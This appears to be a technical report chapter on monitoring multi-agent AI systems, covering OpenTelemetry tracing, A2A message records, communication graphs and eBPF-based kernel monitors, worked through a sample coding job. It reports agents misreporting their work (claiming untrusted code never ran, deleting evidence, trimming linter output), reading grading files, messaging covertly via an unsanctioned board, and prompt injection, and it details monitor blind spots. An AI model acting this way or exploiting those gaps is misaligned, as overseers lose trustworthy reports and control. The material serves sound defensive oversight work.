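OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation not capture instructions, messages or tool results by default, because they are often large and sensitive. It describes three patterns, in which a team records no content, records it on the spans, or stores it elsewhere and puts a reference on the spans.

With content off, spans e3 and e6 both have the name `execute_tool shell`, and neither contains the command, so the descriptions in brackets in the table above would be missing. Nobody could tell from e3 whether the coordinator changed a version number or printed a password. The trace would also lack the coordinator's instructions to the tester and the test output. If a hidden prompt on a web page had taken over the tester, the trace could look the same.

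The remaining data is still useful for finding slow or failing steps, and the token counts offer some indirect evidence. Each model call includes the conversation so far, so a jump from 6,000 to 90,000 input tokens between two calls suggests that a tool returned something very large, though the count doesn't show what it was.

Recording everything on the spans gets expensive because each model call's span stores the conversation again. If each of *n* calls adds *k* tokens, the spans contain *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. A run of 200 calls that add 1,000 tokens each would put 20.1 million tokens on its spans, about a hundred times the 200,000 in the conversation itself. The harness can reduce the total by shortening the conversation along the way, and some instrumentation can truncate messages. OpenTelemetry considers recording everything on the spans best for settings such as pre-production testing,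 where volumes are manageable and privacy rules do not apply or the storage complies with them.

For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately and keeping only a reference in the span. The content can then have its own access rules, and the team could delete it sooner than the trace. An engineer could see that the test command took 54 seconds, while only a responder with extra rights could open the command and its output. The code that uploads the content can also change it first, for example to remove secrets.

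This pattern has two weaknesses. OpenTelemetry has not yet standardized the format of the reference, so one supplier's viewer may be unable to open content that another supplier's software stored. The conventions also call for running the upload code even when sampling drops the span. That could preserve the text of every run, but no span in the database would point to the text of an unsampled run, so the team would need its own index to find it.

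For the library job, I would treat shell commands differently from full prompts, because the commands are short and let the responder answer their first question, while the prompts are long and repetitive.

 A team can capture the commands everywhere and keep full prompts only for high-ranked actions, provided its tools allow the two to be separate.

### Instrumenting the framework or intercepting at a gateway

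The spans described so far come from instrumentation inside the harness. A gateway that relays model calls and MCP calls can also emit spans, without any change to the agents. TrueFoundry sells such a gateway, and a post on its blog, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), describes what a gateway can record: the model the agent requested, the model that answered, delays, token counts, routing and costs. The gateway can't record planning, retrieval or tool use inside the application, or any call that bypasses it.

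In the nine-span trace, a gateway could record the four model calls and, if the change request goes through MCP, span e8. It would miss both shell commands and both agent spans. The harness would have to send a `traceparent` header with each request for the gateway to place its spans in the right trace; otherwise they would be unconnected records.

Instrumentation in the harness can cover all nine, but only where developers have installed it. They often have to add spans by hand for tools that their own code runs. The harness also runs close to the agent, so an agent with an unrestricted shell might be able to change the telemetry settings or send invented spans to the collector. A gateway on a separate machine is harder to tamper with.

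Gateway and harness records have different weaknesses, so a team that can collect both should compare them. If the gateway records four model calls in a run and the harness records three, some code is calling the model without instrumentation. A higher count from the harness means some calls are bypassing the gateway.

### What coding agents emit by themselves

Many companies use a ready-made coding agent and depend on the telemetry its maker has built in. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* compares three of them:

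| Coding agent | Traces | Other telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code Copilot | Yes | Metrics and events for every interaction |
| OpenAI Codex | None listed | Log events and metrics for API requests, tool calls and sessions |
| Claude Code | In beta | Metrics and log events |

Copilot's traces have the same structure as the library job's, with an agent span at the top and model calls and tool executions below it. A team has to switch on the export, and a separate setting, `captureContent`, adds prompts, tool arguments and results all at once. Anyone who wants the shell commands without the prompts would have to filter the data afterwards.

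Log events can contain the same facts as spans, but an analyst has to rebuild the order and links from times and session identifiers. This is manageable for one agent, but when a coordinator and a tester run in separate sessions, the analyst has the same problem as with the missing header.

### Status and version of the conventions

The conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists their status as "Development", and Wang found the same label in the conventions' current repository on 21 August 2026.

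In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of OpenTelemetry's core conventions moved the definitions for generative AI and MCP to a separate repository. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, is now a notice that points there. The new repository had no official release when Wang checked it, and its front page has only "TODO" where the schema address should be. The current conventions therefore have no version number that a contract or an audit could cite. A team can instead record the exact repository revision that its software follows.

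Unfinished conventions cause trouble for monitoring because field names change. According to its change record, FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, renamed its field `fastmcp.session.id` to `mcp.session.id` to match the conventions. An alert that searched for the old name would find nothing after the upgrade, and operators could mistake that for a sign that nothing was wrong.

OpenTelemetry tries to limit the disruption from such changes. Instrumentation that emits version 1.36.0 or earlier of the semantic conventions should keep doing so until someone sets the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. This protects existing alerts, but it also lets two agents in one trace use different names for the same field. After each upgrade, a team can run the library job in a test environment and check that nine spans arrive under one trace identifier, that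 eight of them have a parent in the database, and that every field its alerts depend on is still present.

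## Recording messages between agents

A trace shows that the coordinator called the tester, but by default it doesn't show what the coordinator asked for or what the tester sent back. A record of their messages includes both. Records from many jobs also show patterns that no single trace contains, such as a tester that has started writing to agents it never needed to contact before.

If both agents run in one harness, the harness can log the handover like any other call. Agents from different makers need a common format, such as A2A, which Google published in April 2025. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that almost everything in the guides from 2025, including his own, is now wrong at the field level.

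### How A2A passes work along

In each A2A exchange, one agent is the client and the other is the server. Here the coordinator is the client, because it asks for work, and the tester is the server. The tester publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, version and skills, the addresses where it accepts requests, and how clients must authenticate. The coordinator reads the card and sends a message. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a message has an identifier created by its sender, a role, and one or more parts. Each part holds exactly one of text, the bytes of a file, structured data, or a link to a file.

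The tester can answer a simple request with a message. For longer work, it creates a task with an identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". It returns the results as artifacts, which consist of parts, as messages do. The specification advises against delivering results in messages. A logger that keeps only messages would therefore store the coordinator's request but miss the test results.

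A second identifier, the context, groups related tasks and messages. A finished task accepts no more messages, so if the coordinator wants the tests run again with a longer time limit, it has to start a new task in the same context. *Life of a Task* gives traceability as one reason for this rule, since each artifact then belongs to one unit of work. A direct reply has a context but no task, so a search by task identifier alone won't find it.

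The role field is easy to misread because `ROLE_USER` marks any message from client to server, even when the client is another agent. In the library job, it marks the coordinator's message to the tester. An auditor who counted `ROLE_USER` messages as human instructions would wrongly attribute the coordinator's requests to the engineer.

### What the protocol leaves to the operator

The specification requires servers to encrypt connections in production and authenticate every request, but it is much less demanding about records. Servers should log system errors. A task has a history field for its messages, but that field is a poor log because the server decides which messages to keep and may return fewer than the client asks for. A client that loses its connection can also permanently miss status updates.

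A2A message bodies don't name the sender, so a team that logs only the bodies won't know which client made a request. According to Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, guidance written before version 1.0 of the protocol, identity travels in the web request's headers instead. The FIPA Agent Communication Language, which predates language models, gave every message fields for its sender and receiver, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* by Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026).

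Google recommends that clients and servers pass trace context in the standard headers, log task identifiers on both sides, and keep an audit trail of task creation, critical state changes and sensitive actions. Products differ in how they follow these recommendations. Splunk's *A2A* documentation, for example, describes a product that puts the trace context in the message's metadata. A receiver that checks only the headers would miss it, so the sending and receiving teams need to agree beforehand on where to put it.

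The official A2A toolkits can emit telemetry, but it is optional. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Alpha2 Released* shows that Java developers have to add separate telemetry packages for the client and the server. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare writes that builders complain about a gap in observability, and he advises them to start emitting spans with task and context identifiers before they have many agents.

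### The traceability extension

Developers can add functions to A2A through extensions, which an agent declares in its card. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, describe one for traceability. An agent that supports it produces a `ResponseTrace`, a log of the requests it made while doing the work. The log consists of steps of two types. A `ToolInvocation` is a call to a tool, such as a function or an API, and an `AgentInvocation` is a call to another agent. If the second agent supports the extension too, its trace can sit inside the first agent's. For the library job the result might look like this:

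```
ResponseTrace of the coordinator
  ToolInvocation: shell (change the version number)
  AgentInvocation: tester
    ResponseTrace of the tester
      ToolInvocation: shell (run the tests)
  ToolInvocation: open_change_request
```

Model calls don't appear, because the extension has no step type for them, and neither does the connection to the unlisted address. The nested trace is the complete, end-to-end view that Stephens and colleagues describe only if every agent supports the extension and reports all its steps. Each agent writes its own part, so a tester controlled by a hidden prompt could leave out a step. Still, when the second agent belongs to another company, the trace may be the client's only account of what happened inside it.

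The trace can also be missing without any error. A client requests an extension by naming it in a header, and a server that doesn't support it should normally ignore the extension and do the work anyway. The coordinator's harness should therefore check that a trace came back. aion publishes another extension with the same name, "Traceability", but it sends trace context to the server, and aion advises servers not to return any trace data in the response. A buyer told that a product supports A2A traceability should ask which of the two it supports.

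### Where to capture messages

A2A has a sender and a receiver but no observer. a2a-testbed's *The Observer Pattern*, the documentation of an independent tool for testing groups of agents, calls this a defensible choice that leaves operators to assemble the monitoring themselves. They can put the recorder in several places:

| Capture point | What it records | Who could falsify the record | Cost | Encrypted traffic | Exchanges with another company |
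|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each agent | Messages, with the model and tool calls around them | The agent's own software | Work on every agent | Readable before encryption | One's own side only |
| Proxy beside each agent | Messages that pass through the proxy | Whoever controls the proxy | One more program per agent | Readable if the proxy decrypts it | Requests and replies at one's own end |
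| Central gateway or broker | Messages that pass through the gateway | Whoever controls the gateway | One system that every job depends on | Readable if the gateway decrypts it | Requests and replies at one's own end |
| Network listener | Addresses, times and sizes | Whoever controls the network | Low | Contents unreadable | Addresses and times at one's own end |

Instrumenting the agents themselves gives the most detailed record. In Splunk's example, a single trace shows the planning agent's decision to delegate, the message itself, and the second agent's model and tool calls. But every team has to install compatible instrumentation, and according to a2a-testbed, each new agent becomes an integration project.

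A proxy is a program that relays an agent's traffic, often on the same machine, and it can record messages without cooperation from the agent's developers. It decrypts each message, copies it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. Anyone who breaks into the proxy can therefore read everything that passes through it, including the credentials in the headers. The log will also miss any messages the agents send by other routes unless the operator blocks those routes.

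A gateway concentrates the same work and risk in one place. Wang and colleagues survey several logging designs, including one by Mishra and colleagues that intercepts delegated work at a gateway shared by all agents, so that it can connect actions across unrelated components. Some companies already have a shared point like this because their agents communicate through a broker. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes a system that carries A2A messages over an event broker's topics, which a recorder could subscribe to. If the recorder fails, the operator has to choose between stopping all handovers and letting them pass unrecorded. Stopping makes sense for deployments, but a library's test run could probably go ahead unrecorded.

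Brokers can also change identifiers. In a network built with MuleSoft's broker, each broker issues its own task and context identifiers to its caller and maps them to the identifiers it received from the next broker. The first client receives only the first broker's identifiers. A search for the client's task identifier would stop at that broker, so the log has to keep the mapping.

Mixed versions are another problem for any recorder that parses messages. A2A version 1.0 removed the `kind` field, which held an object's type, but Solace's sample message still contains it. If the recorder stores the `A2A-Version` header with each message, an analyst can use it to work out how to read the message. A request without the header counts as version 0.3.

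A company's recorder cannot capture what another company's agent does after it receives a message. The two companies can still check that they hold the same messages by comparing identifiers and hashes, without exchanging the content. They can also share trace identifiers, but a2a-testbed advises a careful privacy review first.

A2A lets several clients follow one task, and the server must send all of them the same events in the same order. An audit program with the right permissions could therefore collect status changes and artifacts without a proxy, but it would see only what the tester published. The first event contains the task and can carry its history, so the program might see the coordinator's original request, but the protocol doesn't guarantee this.

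### The message record

Whatever the capture point, a useful message record needs seven fields, and A2A supplies only some of them directly.

| Field | Where the recorder can find it |
|---|---|
| Sender | For a request, the credential in its headers; for a reply, the server's verified identity |
| Receiver | The address the message went to, and a hash of the agent card that gave the address |
| Task | The task and context identifiers in the message, or in the response if the message created the task |
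| Message it answers | The request that this response belongs to |
| Content or its hash | The parts of the message and of any artifacts |
| Authority invoked | The version of the authority boundary, the permission used and the token's identifier |
| Time | The clocks of the sending and the receiving machine |

The receiver's name alone is weak evidence of which agent received a message. Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. A record that listed only the name "tester" would look normal, but one that included the address would reveal the attack. Cards can carry a digital signature that exposes such a change, but only if the client verifies it. Where several agents share one address, the record also needs the `tenant` value, which routes each request to the right agent.

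A2A messages have no field that identifies the message they answer. When a reply comes back over the same connection as the request, the recorder can pair the two itself. For updates that arrive later, it has to use the task identifier, which doesn't show which of the task's messages prompted the update. Senders can record the link by putting the earlier message's identifier in the metadata.

Two recorders can produce different hashes of the same message if one of them reorders the fields or adds a space. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which A2A already uses for signing agent cards, standardizes these details, and a team can apply it to messages too. If a message part holds only a link to a file, its hash covers the link and not the file. Someone could replace the file later without changing that hash, so the recorder has to hash the file when the receiver fetches it.

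The log should record the authority for each message rather than once for the whole task. An A2A agent can pause a task to ask for permission, and Ghumare explains that a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages on the same task. If the log stored one permission per task, an auditor could wrongly conclude that a single approval covered every later message.

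Here are the delegation message from the library job and the reply to it. In this run, the clock on the tester's machine is a few seconds wrong.

| Field | Delegation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Record | r1 | r2 |
| Sender | coordinator, run c-412 | tester, run t-977 |
| Receiver | tester, at the address in its card | coordinator, run c-412 |
| Task and context | task-7 (created by this message), ctx-3 | task-7 (completed), ctx-3 |
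| Answers | nothing | r1 |
| Content | "Run all tests with the new library version", hash 5e1c… | Test output, all passed, hash 9b07… |
| Authority | Boundary version 12: start one tester | Boundary version 12: run the code's tests |
| Sent | 14:01:04.5 | 14:01:59.4 |
| Received | 14:01:01.6 | 14:02:02.5 |

An auditor can tell from these two records who gave the tester its task and under which permission. Neither record gives any sign of the unlisted address. The request was proper, and the reply was accurate but incomplete.

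### Putting events in order

According to the first record, the tester received the task 2.9 seconds before the coordinator sent it. Each machine stamps events with its own clock, and the tester's is slow. Synchronising clocks over the network reduces these errors, but events closer together than the remaining error can still appear in the wrong order.

The reply link establishes the order here, because an answer can't come before the question. It also lets an investigator measure the clock error, because a message can't arrive before it is sent. The delegation appears to have arrived 2.9 seconds before it was sent, so the tester's clock is at least 2.9 seconds behind the coordinator's. The reply appears to have taken 3.1 seconds, so the tester's clock is at most 3.1 seconds behind. If the error stayed constant during the run, adding 3 seconds to the tester's times, including the time of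 the connection to the unlisted address, converts them to the coordinator's clock to within a tenth of a second.

A logical clock can help where reply links are missing. It is a counter that tracks which event could have influenced which, without using the time of day. In the simplest version, the Lamport clock, each agent adds one to its counter *L* at every event and includes the value in every message. An agent that receives a message with value *t* sets its counter to max(*L*, *t*) + 1. In the library job, the coordinator changes the version number at count 1 and sends the task at 2. The tester receives it at 3, runs the tests at 4 and replies at 5. The coordinator receives the reply at 6 and opens the change request at 7.

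Each cause has a lower number than its effect, but an event can also have a lower number than one it didn't cause. Suppose the coordinator had also edited a file while it waited. That edit would get the number 3 and the test run 4, although neither message connects the two. A vector clock, which keeps one counter per agent, avoids this false order. With the coordinator's count first, the edit is (3, 0) and the test run is (2, 2). One event comes before another only if none of its counts is higher and at least one is lower. Neither event meets that condition, so the log gives no order for them.

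A2A has no field for these counters, though the metadata can hold them. A vector also grows with the number of agents, so a team with hundreds may prefer reply links and Lamport clocks. Neither kind of clock can record an influence that didn't come through a message, so both would miss the connection between the two events if the tester read the file that the coordinator had just edited.

### The communication graph

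Message records from many jobs combine into a graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow from each sender to each receiver. Suppose that the coordinator runs forty times in a day, and that the company's records for that day contain these arrows:

| Sender | Receiver | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Tester | 40 |
| Tester | Coordinator | 40 |
| Tester | Documentation agent | 1 |
| Documentation agent | Nine other agents, one message each | 9 |

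A rise from 80 messages to 90 probably wouldn't trigger an alert on total volume. On the graph, the single message from the tester to the documentation agent stands out, because the tester has no reason to write to that agent under the authority boundary. The next row shows fan-out, the number of different agents that one agent contacts. Contacting nine agents could be normal for an agent that announces changes, so it is more useful to compare the documentation agent's fan-out with its own past.

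The content hashes show whether one message is spreading. If the documentation agent passed on what it got from the tester, all nine messages would contain a part with the same hash as a part of the tester's message. Hashing each part separately matters because an agent that forwards text usually wraps it in a new message with a new identifier. If a language model rewords the text, no hash will match, and the analyst has to compare the wording, which requires the stored content, or use the order of events.

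The graph can only distinguish agents that the team identifies separately. If five agents share an account, they appear as one point with a suspiciously wide range of contacts. When agents communicate through a gateway, network traffic shows only each agent's connection to the gateway, so the team has to build the graph from the gateway's log. The team also has to merge repeated deliveries, because A2A senders may retry a message, and counting each retry would overstate the traffic between two agents.

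Some checks require the whole graph of messages between agents. a2a-testbed gives the example of a rule that some agent must acknowledge every message from one agent to another within a set time. Its test environment copies each message to an observer, along with a record of what the test's script intended, so a developer can compare the two. The observer only supplies the traffic, so developers have to attach their own checks for changes in an agent's behaviour. A companion specification, Yathartha, distinguishes between agents that have drifted from their usual behaviour and agents that nobody has ever measured on the task, because treating the second group as drift causes false alarms. The testbed's documentation gives no detection rates, and the observer is for tests only.

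A team should therefore measure its own false alarm rate before it relies on such a check. Suppose a company's agents exchange 2,000 messages a day and a check wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes 600 false alarms in a 30-day month. If the month also contains one real attack and the check catches it, only one alert in 601 is real. The team can find its actual number of false alarms by running the check on a month of old records, and can reduce that number considerably by alerting once per new pair of agents instead of once per message.

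### Messages outside the protocol

Agents can also pass information through a resource that nobody provided for the purpose, such as a shared cache or file store. One agent writes something there and another reads it later. OpenAI's agents did this with an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. No A2A message passes between the agents, so even a complete log of A2A traffic would not record the exchange.

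Shared resources need usage records of their own. For each read and write, the record should give the run that made it, the object, a hash of the content, its size and the time. An analyst can then add a second kind of arrow to the graph, from a run that writes an object to any other run that reads that version of it, to show that information may have passed between them. The inventory of agents already lists the systems each one can reach, so any system listed under two or more agents is a candidate for these records.

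Most such arrows will be harmless. The tester has to read the code that the coordinator has just changed, and if fifty runs read a configuration file, there will be fifty arrows from whoever last edited it. The arrows worth a person's time connect agents that have no shared task, or involve an object that the reading agent didn't need for its task. Even then, the record shows only that a run read the object, so someone has to check the agent's transcript to find out whether the content changed what it did.

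Recording every read of a busy cache takes a lot of resources, and reducing the amount of sharing often takes fewer. If each run has its own storage area and read-only access to common files, one run can't leave anything in either place for another to find. Operators can then keep full usage records for the few places where runs must still write to common storage. Each run also needs its own credential for that storage so that the records show which run used it.

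## Recording what commands do to machines and networks

The tester's span for the test command ends without an error, and the tester reports that all tests passed. Both records are accurate, but they leave out the programs the command started, the files those programs changed and the connection one of them opened. If the tests had used a cloud account, they might also have created a server that is still running. Evidence of such effects has to come from system events, which the operating system, network or cloud platform records independently of the harness.

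### When the report and the effects differ

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with an independent record of what had run on their machines. The agents had a routine data-processing task in a folder where the researchers had planted a file of untrusted code, which only wrote a harmless marker file when it ran. A monitor outside the agents' environment recorded every change to the files.

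The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, which covered 15 models. Agents expressed some awareness of a risk during 46 of the runs but mentioned the problem in only 13 of the 62 final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent stated that the code had never run, although the monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

Inspecting the machine afterwards would not have reliably shown whether the code had run. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent deleted or overwrote the marker file. In a trial where the code never ran, the agent saved its own report under the marker's name, so a simple check for that file would have wrongly indicated that the code had run. All the agents used the same simple harness without network access, and some may have guessed that they were being tested, so the rates could differ in ordinary work.

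An agent's report can also describe a real action but overstate what it showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes, and cut the output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms," which shows that the linter ran but not what it found.

Tests that check only an agent's result can also miss what else the agent did. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded the network traffic and system calls of every program the agents started. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file. The researchers ran each of 77 tasks three times, with tests that checked only the result. Of the tasks where all three runs passed, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18%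 and read the files used for grading in 7%.

### Sources of system events

No single source covers everything a command can do. The table compares the usual ones. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as `example.com` into numeric addresses. A cloud platform's control plane is the interface customers use to create and configure servers, storage and permissions.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
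|---|---|---|
| Operating system's audit log | System calls that match the team's rules, with the program, account and time | Calls outside the rules; the content of network traffic |
| eBPF programs in the Linux kernel | Program starts, file operations and connections, at the points the team chose | Activity at other points; work within one program's memory |
| DNS log | Which machine looked up which name, and when | Which program asked; whether a connection followed; connections straight to a numeric address |
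| Outbound proxy log | Destination, time and amount of data, with the content if the proxy decrypts it | Traffic that bypasses the proxy, as when a program ignores its proxy settings |
| Cloud control-plane log | Which credential created, changed or deleted a resource | Activity inside a server; often, reads of stored data |
| Receiving service's log | Requests that arrived, with the account and outcome | What happened on the sender's machine |

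A program in the sandbox can't edit the network logs. But the logs usually identify a machine rather than a program, so two runs on one machine would be hard to separate.

The control-plane log is the best place to find resources that outlast the job. A test could start a cloud server and never shut it down, and the server would keep running after the tester's sandbox was deleted. Teams should check which events their log covers. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, logs changes to resources by default, but logs reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns that on. Here too, each run needs its own credential.

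The operating system can identify the program behind a network connection, and investigators often turn the system's records into a provenance graph. *Minos* (2026) describes the points of such a graph as processes (running programs) and files, and the arrows as dependencies between them, such as one process starting another. Investigators can follow the arrows backwards from a suspicious connection to the command that led to it.

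### How eBPF works

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs must go through it to open files, start other programs or use the network. eBPF, short for extended Berkeley Packet Filter, lets an administrator load small programs into the Linux kernel without modifying it. The administrator attaches each program to a hook, a point such as the start of a process or the opening of a connection, and the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that point.

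Before loading an eBPF program, the kernel checks that it will finish and access only permitted memory. The program can keep data in tables called maps and send events through a buffer to ordinary software. To watch the tester, one eBPF program could add each new process to a map if its parent is already there. Another could check whether each process that opens a connection is in the map and, if so, send out its process ID, the address and the time.

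A large part of eBPF's appeal is that it can discard unrelated events before they are copied out of the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this copying is a known source of overhead in traditional auditing and can limit how many events a system collects. However, installing an eBPF program requires administrator rights, and an attacker who controls the kernel can change what the program reports.

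A kernel-level monitor's coverage also depends on which hooks it uses. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent can act, and they calculate that a control in the kernel could observe 13 of them however the deployment is set up. They then ran 15 test actions against *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on an agent and everything it starts. It checked only seven of the actions, because its hooks did not cover the rest. A buyer can therefore tell little about a product's coverage from the phrase "kernel-level monitoring" unless the supplier also lists the hooks.

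A team can borrow a precaution from this experiment, in which the researchers' software attempted a forbidden action before each measurement and continued only once the denial appeared in the records. To test its monitoring, the team could make a harmless connection from the sandbox to a test address and check that the event is recorded. If it isn't, the team knows the recorder is broken before it needs the records to investigate an incident.

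Kernel hooks can also block actions. *ContractWarden* (2026) uses them to deny an operation before it has an effect. The team still needs a record of the operations the hooks allow.

### AgentSight: from the model's output to its effects

AgentSight matches model traffic with system events. The agent's software encrypts that traffic, so a recorder on the network can't read it. Zheng and colleagues therefore attach eBPF probes to the encryption library's send and receive functions. The probes copy each prompt just before encryption and each response just after decryption. A separate eBPF program records process starts, file operations and connections, and a filter in the kernel drops events from programs the agent did not start.

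AgentSight then uses three signals to connect a response to its effects:

- **Process lineage:** the program descends from the agent's process.
- **Time:** the event comes shortly after a model response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response appears again in a system call.

The second language model that reviews the combined record also gives an explanation and a confidence score.

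Besides the staged attack in which an agent sent out a file of user accounts, Zheng and colleagues describe two cases of wasted work. In one, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight detected the unusual use of resources, and the second model identified the loop. In the other, six coding agents worked on the same project, and the record of 3,153 events showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked. These demonstrations don't show how many attacks or loops AgentSight would miss.

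The researchers measured how much AgentSight slowed down three tasks, running each three times with it and three times without. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. These figures are rough, because the 4.9% slowdown was only 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task and agents' running times vary a lot between runs. In *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three runs of one coding task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

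### One tool call, many processes

A kernel event contains a process number and perhaps a file path or address, but no tool call identifier, so someone has to work out which call caused it. A test command starts a shell, which starts a test runner, and on a large project the runner can start hundreds of short-lived programs. Some of these may keep running after the tool call has returned.

Matching recorded events to the command that caused them is harder when an agent repeats commands. *AgentCgroup* studied 144 runs of coding tasks with two models and found that, in at least 85% of the tasks with each model, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row. Each attempt can start programs with the same names and open the same files, so matching by name alone could pick the wrong attempt.

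Following the process tree separates the attempts if each one has its own shell. It fails when the agent hands work to a program outside the tree, such as the scheduler Linux uses to run jobs at set times. It can also fail when a parent process ends before its child, because Linux then gives the child a new parent. The recorder therefore has to save the original parent when the child starts. It also has to save start times, because the kernel reuses process numbers.

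A time window can be used without knowing the tree, but any program that happens to run at the same moment looks related. A longer window catches more of the delayed effects, but also more coincidences.

Linux control groups offer a more reliable way to track processes that outlive their parents. A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, and each new process starts in its parent's group. *AgentCgroup*, by Zheng and colleagues, aligns these groups with tool calls to limit memory use. A monitoring team could use the same arrangement to mark every process that belongs to a call and stop any that remain when the call ends. The method was tested only for managing resources, and it would still miss a job handed to the scheduler.

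### AgentLoupe: labels that travel through files

Suppose an agent writes a script, schedules it for the next hour and exits. When the scheduler runs the script, the new process does not descend from the agent, and the time window has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with labels that pass from one process or file to the next.

AgentLoupe intercepts model traffic in much the same way as AgentSight, but while still in the kernel, it assigns an identifier to the prompt. The process that sent the prompt carries this identifier as a label, and any process it starts inherits the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label too. Any process that later opens or executes the file also gets the label, even if it has no other connection to the agent. Network connections within the machine also carry labels.

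Labels can spread too far. If a labelled process edits a settings file that every program opens, the label soon spreads to most of the machine. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new, independent prompt a fresh label and recording a link to the old one. It also stops older labels from replacing newer ones.

The researchers tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent scheduled a script that later opened a remote-control connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries and linked the script, the scheduler and the connection to the original request. In the other, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file that agents read at the start of their work, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file's label. A language model then reviewed each record and rated both attacks threat level 5, with confidence scores of 0.95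 and 0.90.

These cases show that labels can persist through a delay and a change of session. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed both connections, because each crosses from one process tree to another. This follows from AgentSight's design, but they leave a direct comparison on such attacks to future work. They did not measure how often AgentLoupe attaches a label wrongly or fails to attach one. In the scheduled attack, one label covered five exchanges with the model, so an investigator would need further evidence to find the exact tool call.

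They did compare running times, over five runs per task on one machine:

| Task | Slowdown with AgentSight | Slowdown with AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | 7.7% |

When AgentLoupe ran without passing labels between processes and files, the compiling task finished 0.1% faster than with no monitoring. Recording therefore added almost no time to this task, and nearly all of the 7.7% overhead came from passing labels.

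Agent-Warden, the system by Cui and colleagues, also passes labels through files. In their test, a script started by an agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two versions of the software on two types of processor. Langfuse, an application-level tracing tool, could not follow the chain past the file because the file carried no trace identifiers. The researchers built this workload to produce a known chain, so the result confirms that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't show whether it would handle an unfamiliar attack. Agent-Warden caused a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%.

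Agent-Warden does not yet track network connections, so on its own it would not reveal the unlisted address. It also loses its file labels when the machine restarts and can lose them when memory runs short. When a process finishes, Agent-Warden by design passes a label from it to its parent process, even if the parent never used the result, which creates some false links.

| Method | False links | Missed links |
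|---|---|---|
| Process tree | Programs the harness starts for its own purposes; reused process numbers | Work handed to a scheduler or another service |
| Time window | Anything else that runs at that moment | Delayed effects |
| Propagated label | Programs that open a labelled file without using its content | Influence through a route without a hook; lost labels; other machines |

For most teams, the process tree or a control group per call is the sensible default, since both are easy to explain to an auditor. Labels are worth the extra overhead where agents can schedule jobs or leave files for other programs.

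### Joining the events to the tester's span

In the library job, span e6 covers the test command. By the clock on the tester's machine, it starts at 14:01:05.0 and ends at 14:01:59.0 without an error. These are the main system events from the same run:

| Event | Time | Process | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 14:01:05.1 | 4120 | 4007 (harness) | Shell starts with the test command |
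| k2 | 14:01:05.3 | 4121 | 4120 | Test runner starts |
| k3 | 14:01:22.0 | 4188 | 4121 | Helper program from the new library version starts |
| k4 | 14:01:22.1 | 4188 | 4121 | Opens `config/test.env`, a settings file |
| n1 | 14:01:25.2 | unknown | unknown | Sandbox looks up `files.example.net` (DNS log) |
| k5 | 14:01:22.3 | 4188 | 4121 | Connects to 203.0.113.7 |
| k6 | 14:01:58.8 | 4121 | 4120 | Test runner exits with code 0, which means success |
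| k7 | 14:02:31.0 | 4188 | 1 | Helper closes the connection and exits; 1.8 kB sent, 46 kB received |

The investigator first uses the sandbox's identifier to find the run, t-977. Event k1 comes 0.1 seconds after e6 starts, its parent is the harness, and its command matches the one saved with the span, so k1 belongs to e6. The investigator then follows the parent numbers from the shell to the test runner, and then to the helper that opened the connection.

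The DNS lookup came just before the connection, although its logged time is later. The DNS server's clock agrees with the coordinator's, which is 3 seconds ahead of the tester's, so the lookup happened at 14:01:22.2 on the tester's clock. The DNS log shows that the lookup returned 203.0.113.7. This address is outside the authority boundary, which allows only the code host and the package registry.

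Process lineage is the only one of AgentSight's three signals that would link the helper to the tester. The helper connected 17.3 seconds after the model's response, far outside the time window, and the address never appeared in the model's output. The helper kept running for 32 seconds after the tool call ended. By then its parent had exited and Linux had made process 1 its new parent, so someone who looked only at the last event would find no link to the test runner. The coordinator opened the change request while the connection was still open.

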